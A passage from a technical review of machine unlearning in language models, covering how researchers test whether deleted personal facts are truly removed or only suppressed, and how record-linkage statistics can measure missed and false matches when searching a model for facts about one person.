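Most earlier benchmarks used only direct questions and chains, and the results suggest that testing only these can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method, which subtracts the weight change produced by training on the unwanted material, had a forget quality of 59.0% on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on backward reasoning. Gradient ascent had its best result on backward reasoning (88.6%) and its worst on elimination (33.3%).

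A third method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, scored −43.9% on backward reasoning, meaning that accuracy rose after unlearning. The hardest form of question varied by method, so a test should include several forms.

GPT-4o wrote the questions and other language models checked them, so some may be flawed. Elimination questions also narrow down the possible answers, so a model could get some right without the deleted fact. But the methods differ so much on the same questions that poor questions alone probably don't explain the differences.

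### Facts that belong to other people

To stop a model from inferring a deleted fact, an editor could also delete the facts that support it, but many of those are about other people or organisations. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting damage. In one of its examples, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

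The DUMIC method first searches for facts that connect the subject and object of the target. It asks the model about each entity it reaches and reads the model's middle layers for related names that the answers left out. Reading the layers raised the share of targets with at least one verified connection from 76% to 93% in Gemma 4 31B, and from 91% to 96% in Qwen3.5-27B. The search took about 80 seconds per target.

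DUMIC then chooses which facts to remove by calculating a *minimum cut*, the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every connection it has found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts with lower confidence.

In each model, Wang and colleagues tested the 100 targets with the most known connections. They compared removing only the target, removing every supporting fact found, and removing the minimum cut. The table shows the results for NPO combined with training on facts to keep. The forgetting score measures how far the method weakened the connections, and the nearby score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. Higher is better for both scores.

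| Facts removed | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma changed about 80% of its answers about nearby facts. Removing the same facts with plain gradient ascent reduced both the nearby score and the score on a reasoning test to zero, so the perfect forgetting score of 1.000 in that run came from a broken model. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage and worked well in Qwen, but in Gemma it lost much of the extra forgetting.

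The forgetting score is also an average over connections, so a score of 0.883 could leave many of the targets with one usable connection, which is enough to infer the fact. In Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search found fewer of the connections for the additional targets. A well-known person could easily have more than 200 facts to remove.

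DUMIC's weights do not depend on whom a fact concerns. In the Flores example, if the model is equally confident in every fact, the minimum cut includes the fact about Wyatt's father because this requires the fewest deletions. But that fact concerns only Wyatt and Xavier, neither of whom made the request. An editor could instead give a weight of 1 to each fact that mentions Camila and 3 to each fact that does not. Excluding the target, which must be removed in either case, the facts about Wyatt's mother and father would have a total weight of 4, while the fact about his mother and both sides of the marriage would total 3. The minimum cut would then keep the fact about Wyatt's father.

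Even this choice removes the facts that Camila is Wyatt's mother and Xavier's wife. Changing the costs cannot prevent that, because these facts are part of Camila's record as well as theirs. If the facts stay, anyone who asks about Wyatt will learn his mother's name, but removing them deletes correct information about two people who may want it kept. The same conflict arises over Tyka Nelson's brother. The editor has to decide which shared facts to remove before testing the model, because their removal will count as damage if they are listed as neighbour facts and as success if they are in the forget set.

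A minimum cut also accounts only for facts the model holds. Someone who knows from a newspaper that Camila is married to Xavier can ask the edited model for the names of Xavier's children and infer who Camila's children are. Preventing this would require deleting the names of Xavier's children too, along with any other fact that would reveal deleted information when combined with public information.

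## Testing whether knowledge is gone or only suppressed

An edited model may stop giving a fact because its weights no longer hold it, or because the edit keeps the stored fact out of the answer. Someone who asks a few questions sees the same refusals and wrong answers either way. If the fact is only suppressed, a differently worded question or further training may make the model give it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Suppose a model has learned 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization. If the year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should come out the same, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols,

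I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly check whether a large model has lost knowledge or only suppressed it, because that would mean training the model many times with different answers. Testers instead ask questions that avoid the entity's name, measure the model's internal states, and retrain it briefly to see how fast the knowledge returns. If any of these tests recovers a fact that nobody could have guessed, the model still held it. Failure to recover the fact may mean that it is gone or that the tests were too weak.

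Questions that avoid the name can use an alias, a description, a related fact or another language. The multi-step questions about Tom Cruise's country work this way. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes three levels of testing. The first repeats the benchmark's own questions, and most benchmarks stop there. The second changes the form of the questions but not their meaning. The third tries to recover the knowledge, including by retraining the model.

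### Traces in the hidden states

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of each of 587 facts. They then converted the hidden states of earlier layers into words, much as Geva and colleagues had done for Joe Montana, to get 20 candidate answers for each fact. The deleted answer was among these up to 38% of the time. Sampling 20 answers to reworded questions found it 29% of the time. Patil and colleagues count either result as a failure, since someone looking for a phone number could try all 20.

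Some of these answers may be inferences rather than traces of the deleted fact. In the paper's example, the deleted fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, which a model could infer from the word "Madrid".

Replacing an answer can leave more of the original recoverable than blanking it. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to insert a false answer, the original was among the 20 candidates from the hidden states 99% of the time on one dataset and 21% on another. After a correction like the one Schrems wanted, the old date could therefore still be readable inside a model that always gives the new one.

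Editing the hidden states of the earlier layers along with the output cut the success of the hidden-state search from 38% to 2.4%, but reworded questions still recovered the answer 28% of the time. A tester who checked only the hidden states for the original question would have wrongly concluded that the fact was gone.

### ERUF and its two measures

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, by Mahmood and colleagues, combines an unlearning method with a test for suppression. The method, ERUF (Entity Representation Unlearning Framework), has four steps:

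1. Record activations. ERUF runs prompts about the target and about other entities through the model, and records the activations in the MLP blocks. The main dataset has 5,824 prompts about 11 musical acts.
2. Find the direction. After standardising the activations, ERUF calculates d = (average for the target) − (average for the others).
3. Suppress the direction. Let v be d rescaled to length 1. A temporary module changes the hidden state h to h − g(h · v)v, where the gate g runs from 0 to 1 and is half open when h lies three standard deviations further along v than usual.
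4. Make the change permanent. ERUF trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, to prefer the answers that the model gave with the module in place. The training also lowers the probability of the original answers and of the tokens in the target's name.

If v is (1, 0) and h is (4, 3), a fully open gate turns h into (0, 3). The part of the state that points towards the entity disappears, and the rest stays the same.

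Mahmood and colleagues score the result in two ways. The Subject Mention Rate (SMR) is the share of answers that contain the target's name. EL10 covers the first ten tokens of an answer and up to ten words associated with the target:

EL10 = (probability of those words after unlearning) / (their probability before)

A fall from 0.04 to 0.002, for example, gives an EL10 of 0.05. Together the two measures define three outcomes:

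| Outcome | SMR | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, attenuation | 5% or less | Below 1 |
| Type II, obfuscation | 5% or less | Above 1 |
| Type III, instability | Above 5% | Any value |

The boundary for Type I is generous, because an EL10 of 0.99 would qualify. Most of the Type I results were far below it:

| Method | Model | SMR | EL10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERUF | Mistral 3B | 0.52% | 0.054 | I |
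| ERUF | Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 0.020 | I |
| ERUF | Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | II |
| ERUF | Llama 8B | 1.10% | 0.052 | I |
| ERUF | DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 | III |
| ERUF | DeepSeek 8B | 0.00% | 6.19 | II |
| ERUF | Qwen 3B | 0.43% | 1.46 | II |
| ERUF | Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | II |
| ERUF | Qwen 14B | 0.52% | 0.035 | I |
| ERUF | Qwen 32B | 0.08% | 0.024 | I |
| ReGLU | Llama 8B | 1.52% | 13.13 | II |
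| LUNAR | Llama 8B | 56.06% | 7.57 | III |
| Opt-Out | Llama 8B | 50.00% | 1.62 | III |
| SimNPO | Llama 8B | 72.73% | 0.82 | III |

ERUF failed in several of the smaller models. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that unlearning is more stable in larger models, but size alone does not explain the pattern. ERUF worked in Mistral 3B and failed in Llama 3B, and Qwen 8B had a much higher EL10 than Qwen 3B.

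The two measures give the most conflicting results for ReGLU, another method that works on internal representations. The model almost stopped naming the target, but the probability of related words rose thirteenfold. ReGLU would therefore have passed a test that only counted names. SimNPO had the opposite result, as EL10 was slightly lower but the name appeared in nearly three-quarters of the answers.

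#### How much EL10 can show

An EL10 of 13.13 is still weak evidence of how much ReGLU left in the model, because EL10 is a ratio and the starting probability can be tiny. In a separate experiment, ERUF removed five people other than Taylor Swift, and the probability of words related to Swift rose about 22-fold, from about 0.0000009 to 0.00002, although the model mentioned Swift as often as before. ReGLU also did general damage, raising the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about ordinary text) by 51%. In another test on Llama 8B, ReGLU's SMR was 10.6%, and the probability of related words was the lowest among the four comparison methods.

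EL10 also uses the model's output probabilities. It can detect words that the model nearly produced, but it can miss a fact that early layers retrieve and later layers cancel. ERUF has an advantage on this measure too, because its training makes the name's tokens less likely, and EL10 uses those tokens when there are too few related words. Omitting that part of the training raised EL10 in Llama 8B from 0.066 to 1.275. Mahmood and colleagues themselves call EL10 a proxy and "not a proof of irrecoverability".

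#### Indirect questions

A test using nine kinds of indirect question provides better evidence for ERUF because it doesn't depend on EL10 alone. The test set a low bar for recovery. An answer counted if it named the target or contained at least 15% of a list of related words, or if the model gave such words an average probability of at least 0.02. In Llama 3.1-8B, ERUF reduced the recovery rate from 63.89% to 20.15%, while the rate was at least 54% for each of the four comparison methods. ReGLU's answers named the target about as rarely as ERUF's (just under 10% of the time), but its recovery rate was 72%, so most of its recoveries came from related words.

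ERUF did worst when questions pressed for an answer (34%) or used another language (33%). Its results were also less favourable in a small test using RWKU's questions about four singers. The average score for filling gaps in sentences fell only from 0.79 to 0.60, and the score for Taylor Swift fell from 0.90 to 0.80. ERUF also suppressed knowledge of some related musicians that it was supposed to preserve.

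### An audit of what two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare hidden states before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set. The text produces the hidden state B in the original model and U in the unlearned one. The information that B carries about Y has two parts:

I(Y; B) = information found only in B + information shared by B and U

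The first part is *unlearned knowledge* and the second is *residual knowledge*. To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues train a simple classifier on each model's last hidden layer. Both classifiers have to predict Y, and their predictions have to agree. Residual knowledge is the entropy of Y minus the classifiers' average error, measured in bits. If half the texts are in the forget set, Y has an entropy of 1 bit, so an average error of 0.6 bits leaves 0.4 bits of residual knowledge.

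The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality is the benchmark's own score, which compares the model's outputs with those of a model that was never trained on the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
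| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

Gradient difference is gradient ascent with added training on facts to keep. The last row is the most useful check, because if the classifiers were only picking up differences between the texts, they would have found those differences in the retrained model too.

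The other figures are rough. Every row starts from the same original model, so the two kinds of knowledge should add up to the same total, but they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst residual scores.

Residual knowledge helps predict what someone can recover later. Its correlation with the success of a fine-tuning attack was 0.60 in Llama, 0.65 in Gemma and 0.71 in Qwen. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Even the highest correlation leaves about half the variation unexplained. The classifiers detect only whether a text belongs to the forget set. A high score shows that the model still responds to texts about a person as it did before, but the model may be unable to supply a fact such as the person's date of birth.

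### Retraining

The simplest retraining test is to train the model again on the facts it was meant to forget and count the training steps until it states them. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no baseline, because a model that had lost the facts would also learn them eventually.

A control can supply the baseline for relearning speed. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model relearned old associations faster than it learned matched new ones in all three runs. Associations for which the model had first learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage, so practice with the question alone did not explain the result. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports the same effect in a speech model that had lost its first language. The model relearned the language in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on it, a difference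 too small to notice without that comparison. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the relearning model's earliest layers.

The natural control for unlearning is a model trained without the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used one on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly recovered the forgotten answers. Models unlearned with the paper's own method took longer, but not as long as the control.

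No such control exists for a real person in a large commercial model. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for one by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing others. They divide the forgotten facts into five groups, retrain on four groups (628 facts), and ask about the fifth (157 facts). The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They then calculate

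recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers as the unlearning methods. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Invented birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning were easier to remove, with a recovery rate below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers, though it was still high for RMU. Results on invented people, such as the fictional authors in TOFU, may therefore make removal look easier than it would be for a real person like Schrems.

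RMU's result also differs from the audit, in which it had the least residual knowledge, though the two studies used different facts and so don't directly contradict each other. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers can fail to detect information in models treated with RMU even when other methods recover it. A low residual score is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge has been removed.

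Deeb and Roger checked that retraining can uncover hidden facts by building a model in which they knew the facts remained. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on the others quickly raised it to 83%. They warn that the test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network.

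The requirement for independent facts is hard to meet when all the facts concern one person. Retraining a model on someone's birthplace may help it guess their nationality and first language, though not their phone number. A tester could instead retrain the model on forgotten facts about other people and then ask it about the target, much as Guo and colleagues did with athletes.

The form of the retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones brought back the answers, even when those sentences were about other entities, while text about the same entities in a different format did not. A test that retrains only on new articles about the person could therefore miss suppressed facts. A company might also restore those facts by accident when it trains the edited model on ordinary questions and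 answers.

### Other languages

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 1,000 invented actors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each actor has 20 facts, so testers can remove either a whole person or single facts. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the wording of the right one. In the whole-person test, Llama 3B scored 49.2 before unlearning. A model that had never seen the actors still scored 29.2, because even a wrong answer shares some words with the right one. The aim of unlearning is therefore to reach 29.2 rather than zero.

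Training the model to say that it didn't know came closest to the target, at 32.4. It did less well with single facts, scoring 39.5 against a target of 29.6. In the smaller Llama 1B, the same method lowered the score for whole people to 0.10, far below the target. Savelli and colleagues call such refusals a telltale sign that the model has seen the actors before, because a model that had never seen them made up birthdays.

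FAME cannot show whether a fact removed in one language survives in another, because each actor appears in only one language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by translating TOFU into four more languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's fictional authors in one language, made it unlearn a few of them in the same language or another, and scored its answers by meaning. The table shows scores for questions in the language used for teaching.

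| Language of teaching | Before unlearning | After unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English did not affect what the model had learned in Chinese. A tester who asked only in English would have missed this, because the English score for those facts fell from 8 to 3.

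Other studies also found that forgetting carries over unevenly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found mostly language-specific effects, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Results can even differ between scripts of the same language. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts in English, Llama 3 passed TOFU's test in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet but failed it in Hindi's own script. A model may also appear to have forgotten the target in a second language because unlearning damaged its other knowledge there. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), one model unlearned in Arabic scored 0.596 in Arabic on facts it should have kept, but averaged only 0.030 on them in other languages. Every translated test therefore needs questions about other people to detect this damage.

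### Information that the model may never use

Some researchers object that reading a fact from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a classifier may pick up something that merely accompanies the fact, or later layers may ignore the information. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could often read a word's category from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but changing the states along the same directions barely affected the model's predictions. On this view, a trace left after unlearning might be harmless.

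Researchers usually test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes *amnesic probing*, in which researchers delete the information that a classifier found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. After unlearning, it is more useful to undo the suspected block and check whether the answers return.

Xiang and colleagues did this without using the forgotten facts. They made a model unlearn a different set of authors in English and measured the average shift in the hidden states. Subtracting that shift from the hidden states of the first unlearned model restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random shifts of the same size restored much less. Because the shift came from other authors, it could not have supplied the missing answers, so the model must still have held them. The percentages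 are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the shift strength that worked best on the forgotten facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) forecasts recovery in a related way, by reading associations from the middle layers with a tool that earlier work had validated through interventions of this kind.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) argues that unlearning changes the knowledge itself and not only the output. Models recalled facts with many links to other knowledge more often than isolated ones, and one unlearning method reversed this pattern. But suppression could produce the same reversal if it acted most strongly on well-connected facts.

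The objection also matters less for privacy than for explaining how a model works. The European Data Protection Board's test concerns whether information can be extracted, not whether the model uses it, and a fact that the model ignores today may become usable after retraining. Missing a fact that the model does use is more dangerous for the person making the request. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found internal states in image models that changed the answer when researchers swapped them, although classifiers could read little from them. If language models behave the same way, a fact could still influence the answers even if every readout failed to find it.

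## Measuring missed and false matches with record-linkage methods

Finding everything a model has learned about one person takes many decisions about whether a name, a statement or a neuron relates to that person, and some of those decisions will be wrong. Retraining the model or reading its hidden states can show that one fact has survived, but not how many facts the search missed or how many facts about other people it wrongly included. Statisticians who link records about people have long had to measure both kinds of error.

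### Two files with no shared identifier

In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues tried to match 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes the Newcombe team's program as the first automatic solution to the problem. The files had no common ID number for each couple. Both listed surnames, initials, birthplaces and sometimes ages, but any of these could be wrong. In one pair of records, the husband's surname was Ayad in the marriage file and Ayot in the birth file, and the wife's first initial was M in one and B in the other. But her surname, his initials and both birthplaces agreed.

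The program estimated how many times more likely such a mixture was if the records came from one couple than if they came from two, and linked the records if the ratio was high enough. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this approach a mathematical basis. Each field in the records has two probabilities:

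- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people.

Spelling mistakes and changes of name keep m below 1, and coincidences keep u above 0. Each field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

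With base-2 logarithms, the weights are in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio in favour of a match. Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are *conditionally independent*. This means that among true matches, an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely, and among non-matches, a chance agreement in one field doesn't make a chance agreement in another more likely.

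The weight can also depend on the value. Agreement on the first name "Xander" is stronger evidence than agreement on "John", because fewer people share it. The medical database MEDLINE once listed 15,980 publications by authors named "J. Lee", so the name would help little in a search for one of them.

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. They link pairs with weights above the upper one, reject pairs with weights below the lower one, and send the rest to a person for review. To set the thresholds, they sort all possible patterns of agreement from the highest weight to the lowest. They find the upper threshold by adding up, from the top of the list, how often each pattern occurs among non-matches, until the total reaches the share of non-matches they are willing to link by mistake. They find the lower threshold by adding up, from the bottom, how often each pattern occurs among matches, until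 the total reaches the share of matches they are willing to reject. They proved that no other rule with the same comparisons and error limits leaves fewer pairs for review. The proof assumes that the probability of each pattern is known for both matches and non-matches.

### Scoring candidates from a language model

This method applies to a language model only by analogy. The entity's profile replaces one file, and a list of candidates replaces the other. The candidates may be statements the model has produced, prompts that might retrieve something about the entity, or neurons. The task is to decide whether each candidate belongs to the entity. Each kind of candidate needs its own fields, because a field such as occupation doesn't apply to neurons.

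Suppose the candidates are statements, and a searcher compares them with the profile on three fields. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the entity's main name | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Fits the entity's occupation | 0.80 | 0.10 | +3.0 | −2.2 |
| Activates the entity's cell | 0.65 | 0.01 | +6.0 | −1.5 |

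An entity cell rarely activates for statements about anyone else, so its activation is strong evidence of a match. But it misses a third of the statements that do belong, so inactivity is only weak evidence against a match.

A statement about David Guetta under his pseudonym, Jack Back, might disagree on the name but agree on the other two fields. If the cell responds to the pseudonym, the statement would score −3.2 + 3.0 + 6.0, or 5.8 bits. A statement about a namesake might agree only on the name and score 4.2 − 2.2 − 1.5, or 0.5 bits, so the evidence would be almost evenly balanced. A search for the name alone would miss the first statement and wrongly include the second.

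The table shows all eight patterns, with thresholds of 5 and −1 bits.

| Name | Occupation | Cell | Weight | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.2 | 46.8% | 0.005% | Link |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8.0 | 11.7% | 0.045% | Link |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5.8 | 5.2% | 0.095% | Link |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5.7 | 25.2% | 0.495% | Link |
| No | No | Yes | 0.6 | 1.3% | 0.855% | Review |
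| Yes | No | No | 0.5 | 6.3% | 4.455% | Review |
| No | Yes | No | −1.7 | 2.8% | 9.405% | Reject |
| No | No | No | −6.9 | 0.7% | 84.645% | Reject |

This rule links 88.9% of the matches and 0.64% of the non-matches, and rejects 3.5% of the matches. If 200 of 1,000 candidates belong to the entity, about 58 go to a reviewer. Raising the lower threshold to 1 bit would eliminate the review step, but the rule would then reject 11.1% of the matches.

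The weight alone does not give the probability that a candidate belongs to the entity. That also depends on how common matches are:

odds of a match = (odds before comparing the fields) × 2^weight

With 200 matches among 1,000 candidates, the odds that a candidate is a match start at 1 to 4. A score of 5.8 bits multiplies those odds by about 55, which gives a probability of 93%. With only 20 matches among 1,000, the same score gives 53%. A threshold that works for a celebrity may therefore be too low for a private individual about whom the model has learned very little.

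Fellegi and Sunter give two ways to estimate m and u. One uses outside information, such as how common each surname is and how often clerks misspell names. A searcher could similarly count how often a name appears in statements about other people. The other method needs only the number of pairs with each pattern of agreement. Three fields produce eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the counts provide seven independent equations for seven unknowns, which are three values of m, three of u and the number of matches.

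Later researchers mostly use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating which pairs match and re-estimating m and u. Winkler warns in *Matching and Record Linkage* that such methods can divide the pairs by something other than whether they match. With census records, the algorithm may separate pairs that share an address from pairs that do not. If the named person is a singer, it might separate statements about musicians from all other statements.

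### Two false-match rates

Suppose the searcher finishes the review with 190 linked statements, and somebody then checks all 1,000 candidates by hand:

| | Belongs to the entity | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 170 | 20 | 190 |
| Not linked | 30 | 780 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Three error rates follow:

- Missed matches: 30 / 200 = 15% of the statements that belong.
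- Non-matches wrongly linked: 20 / 800 = 2.5% of the statements that do not belong.
- False links: 20 / 190 = 10.5% of the links.

The weights had predicted far fewer errors, with about 193 correct links and five false ones if the reviewer made no mistakes. If the reviewer was careful, a gap this large suggests that the values of m and u were wrong or that the fields were not independent.

The last two rates count the same 20 mistakes but divide them by different totals. Fellegi and Sunter's error limit is a share of the non-matches. Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, developed a way to estimate the false-match rate at each possible cut-off, and their rate is a share of the links. Resnick and Asher, in *Measurement of Type I and Type II Record Linkage Error*, explain the difference with a medical test. A patient who tests positive wants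 to know how likely a positive result is to be right, not how often healthy people test positive. An editor about to remove 190 statements is in the same position as the patient. About one in ten of those statements concerns somebody else, which the figure of 2.5% does not make obvious. (One minus the share of false links is precision, which the purity scores of Sakata and colleagues measure for clusters of names.)

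The gap between the two rates grows when matches are rare. Suppose the searcher checks 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, and still only 200 of them belong to the entity. If the rule still links 85% of the matches and 2.5% of the non-matches, it produces 170 correct links and 245 false ones, so 59% of the links are false. A wider search for missed facts therefore needs a stricter threshold or better fields.

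Confusing the two rates can also make a method look worse than it is. Belin, in *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, tested Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds on a 1986 test census in Los Angeles. With the tolerated error set at 1%, 6.02% of the links were false. Belin attributes the difference to the assumption that the fields are independent, but the two figures could differ even if that assumption held. The 1% limits the share of non-matches that are linked, while the 6.02% is the share of links that are false.

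Belin's data also show that a stricter threshold removes correct links along with false ones. At one threshold, the program made 15,816 links, of which 980 were false. At a much higher threshold, it made 14,175, of which 95 were false. The change removed 90% of the false links but also 756 correct ones, about 5% of all the correct links. Whether an editor should accept that loss depends on how bad it is to leave a fact in the model compared with damaging a fact about somebody else.

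### Estimating the errors from a sample

Few searchers could check every candidate by hand. They could check all the links, since the example has only 190, but the 30 missed matches are harder to find because they are scattered among 810 rejected statements. A random sample of 100 rejected statements would contain about four missed matches, and finding four would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 10 to nearly 80.

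Winkler recommends taking most of the sample from near the thresholds, where most errors occur. In the example, about 81 candidates should have the pattern just below the lower threshold, in which only the occupation agrees. Checking them should find about six of the seven matches that the rule rejects. These predictions depend on m and u, so the sample should also include some candidates with very low scores.

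Belin and Rubin estimate false links by treating the scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for true matches and one for false ones. Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, apply the method at the US Census Bureau. In simplified notation, the formula is

share of links that are false = λF / (λF + (1 − λ)T)

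where λ is the proportion of false pairs in the mixture, F is the share of false pairs that score above the cut-off, and T is the share of true pairs that do. In the example λ is 0.8, F is 0.025 and T is 0.85, which again gives 10.5%.

The method learns the shapes of the two distributions from pairs already known to be matches or non-matches, and those shapes may not fit new data. In Belin's early version, shapes learned from Los Angeles data predicted a false-match rate of 1.96% at one cut-off in St Louis, where the true rate was 1.91%. Shapes learned from St Louis data predicted 4.5% at one cut-off in Los Angeles, where the true rate was 1.3%.

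Layne and colleagues got worse results, with some estimates too high and others too low. For one search of Medicare records, the model predicted 2.22% false matches, but the true rate was 0.004%. For a search of commercial data by date of birth, it predicted 1.67%, but the true rate was 6.6%. The method assumes that the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution after rescaling, but most of the scores were bunched at a few values. A search with three yes-or-no fields would have the same problem, because it can produce only eight scores.

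The method Layne and colleagues used to find the true rates may be more useful for language models. They started with records whose Social Security numbers they had verified, removed the numbers, ran the search, and then used the numbers to check the links. A searcher could do something similar with a known alias, such as by leaving Jack Back off the list of Guetta's names and counting how many statements under that name the search still links to Guetta. The result would probably overstate how well the search handles unknown aliases, since those may be harder to connect to the entity.

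Some checking by hand seems unavoidable. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) describes a way to estimate the rate of false matches without labelled examples when the scores of true matches are clearly separated from those of other pairs. But it concludes that estimating the rates of both missed and false matches without such examples is "likely impossible" in general.

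### When the fields are not independent

Agreement on one field often makes agreement on another more likely. In Winkler's census data, this dependence was moderate among true matches but dramatic among non-matches. For example, spouses or siblings are different people who often share both a surname and an address. Adding the weights for both fields counts much of the same evidence twice and makes relatives look like one person.

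An entity's name and its cell could cause the same problem if the cell responds partly to a surname that namesakes share. Suppose that in the example the cell is wrongly active for 1% of the non-matches, all of them among the 5% that share the name. The cell is then active for a fifth of the namesakes, so once the name agrees, an active cell should add only log₂(0.65 / 0.2), or 1.7 bits, instead of 6.0.

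A statement with the right name and an active cell but the wrong occupation would then score 3.7 bits instead of 8.0 and go to a reviewer. A searcher who kept the old weights would link about 11 of the 800 non-matches instead of the predicted five, even though every value of m and u in the first table would still be correct. Treating several wordings of one question as separate fields would be a more extreme case, because the wordings largely measure the same thing.

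One remedy from record linkage is to estimate how often combinations of fields agree, instead of treating each field separately. Winkler's estimates became much more accurate with a few well-chosen combinations, but choosing them required knowing which pairs were true matches. Using all combinations of up to three fields, with limits on some of the probabilities, worked nearly as well. The limits came from similar matching problems, and a searcher working on a language model may not have any similar problems to take them from.

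A simpler remedy is to review a sample and adjust the weights by hand. For the 1992 US Census of Agriculture, analysts raised the score of pairs that agreed on both surname and first name. To separate namesakes, a searcher would need to lower the score of pairs that agree on the name and the cell but on nothing else.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust" to dependence if the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a later comparison that partly supports this. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. Dependence therefore probably matters most for private individuals, because a searcher has few fields that distinguish them well. Even for famous people, a rule's estimated error rates may be misleading when it links the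 right candidates.

### Candidates lost to early filtering

Comparing every pair of records is rarely possible. Two lists of 300,000 businesses each make 90 billion pairs. In Winkler's example, comparing only businesses with the same postal code reduces these to 30 million. Limiting the comparisons this way is called *blocking*. Searches of language models do it too. MAGE discards items that appear in too few answers, WikiMem asks about a fixed set of properties, and a text search keeps only passages that contain a listed name.

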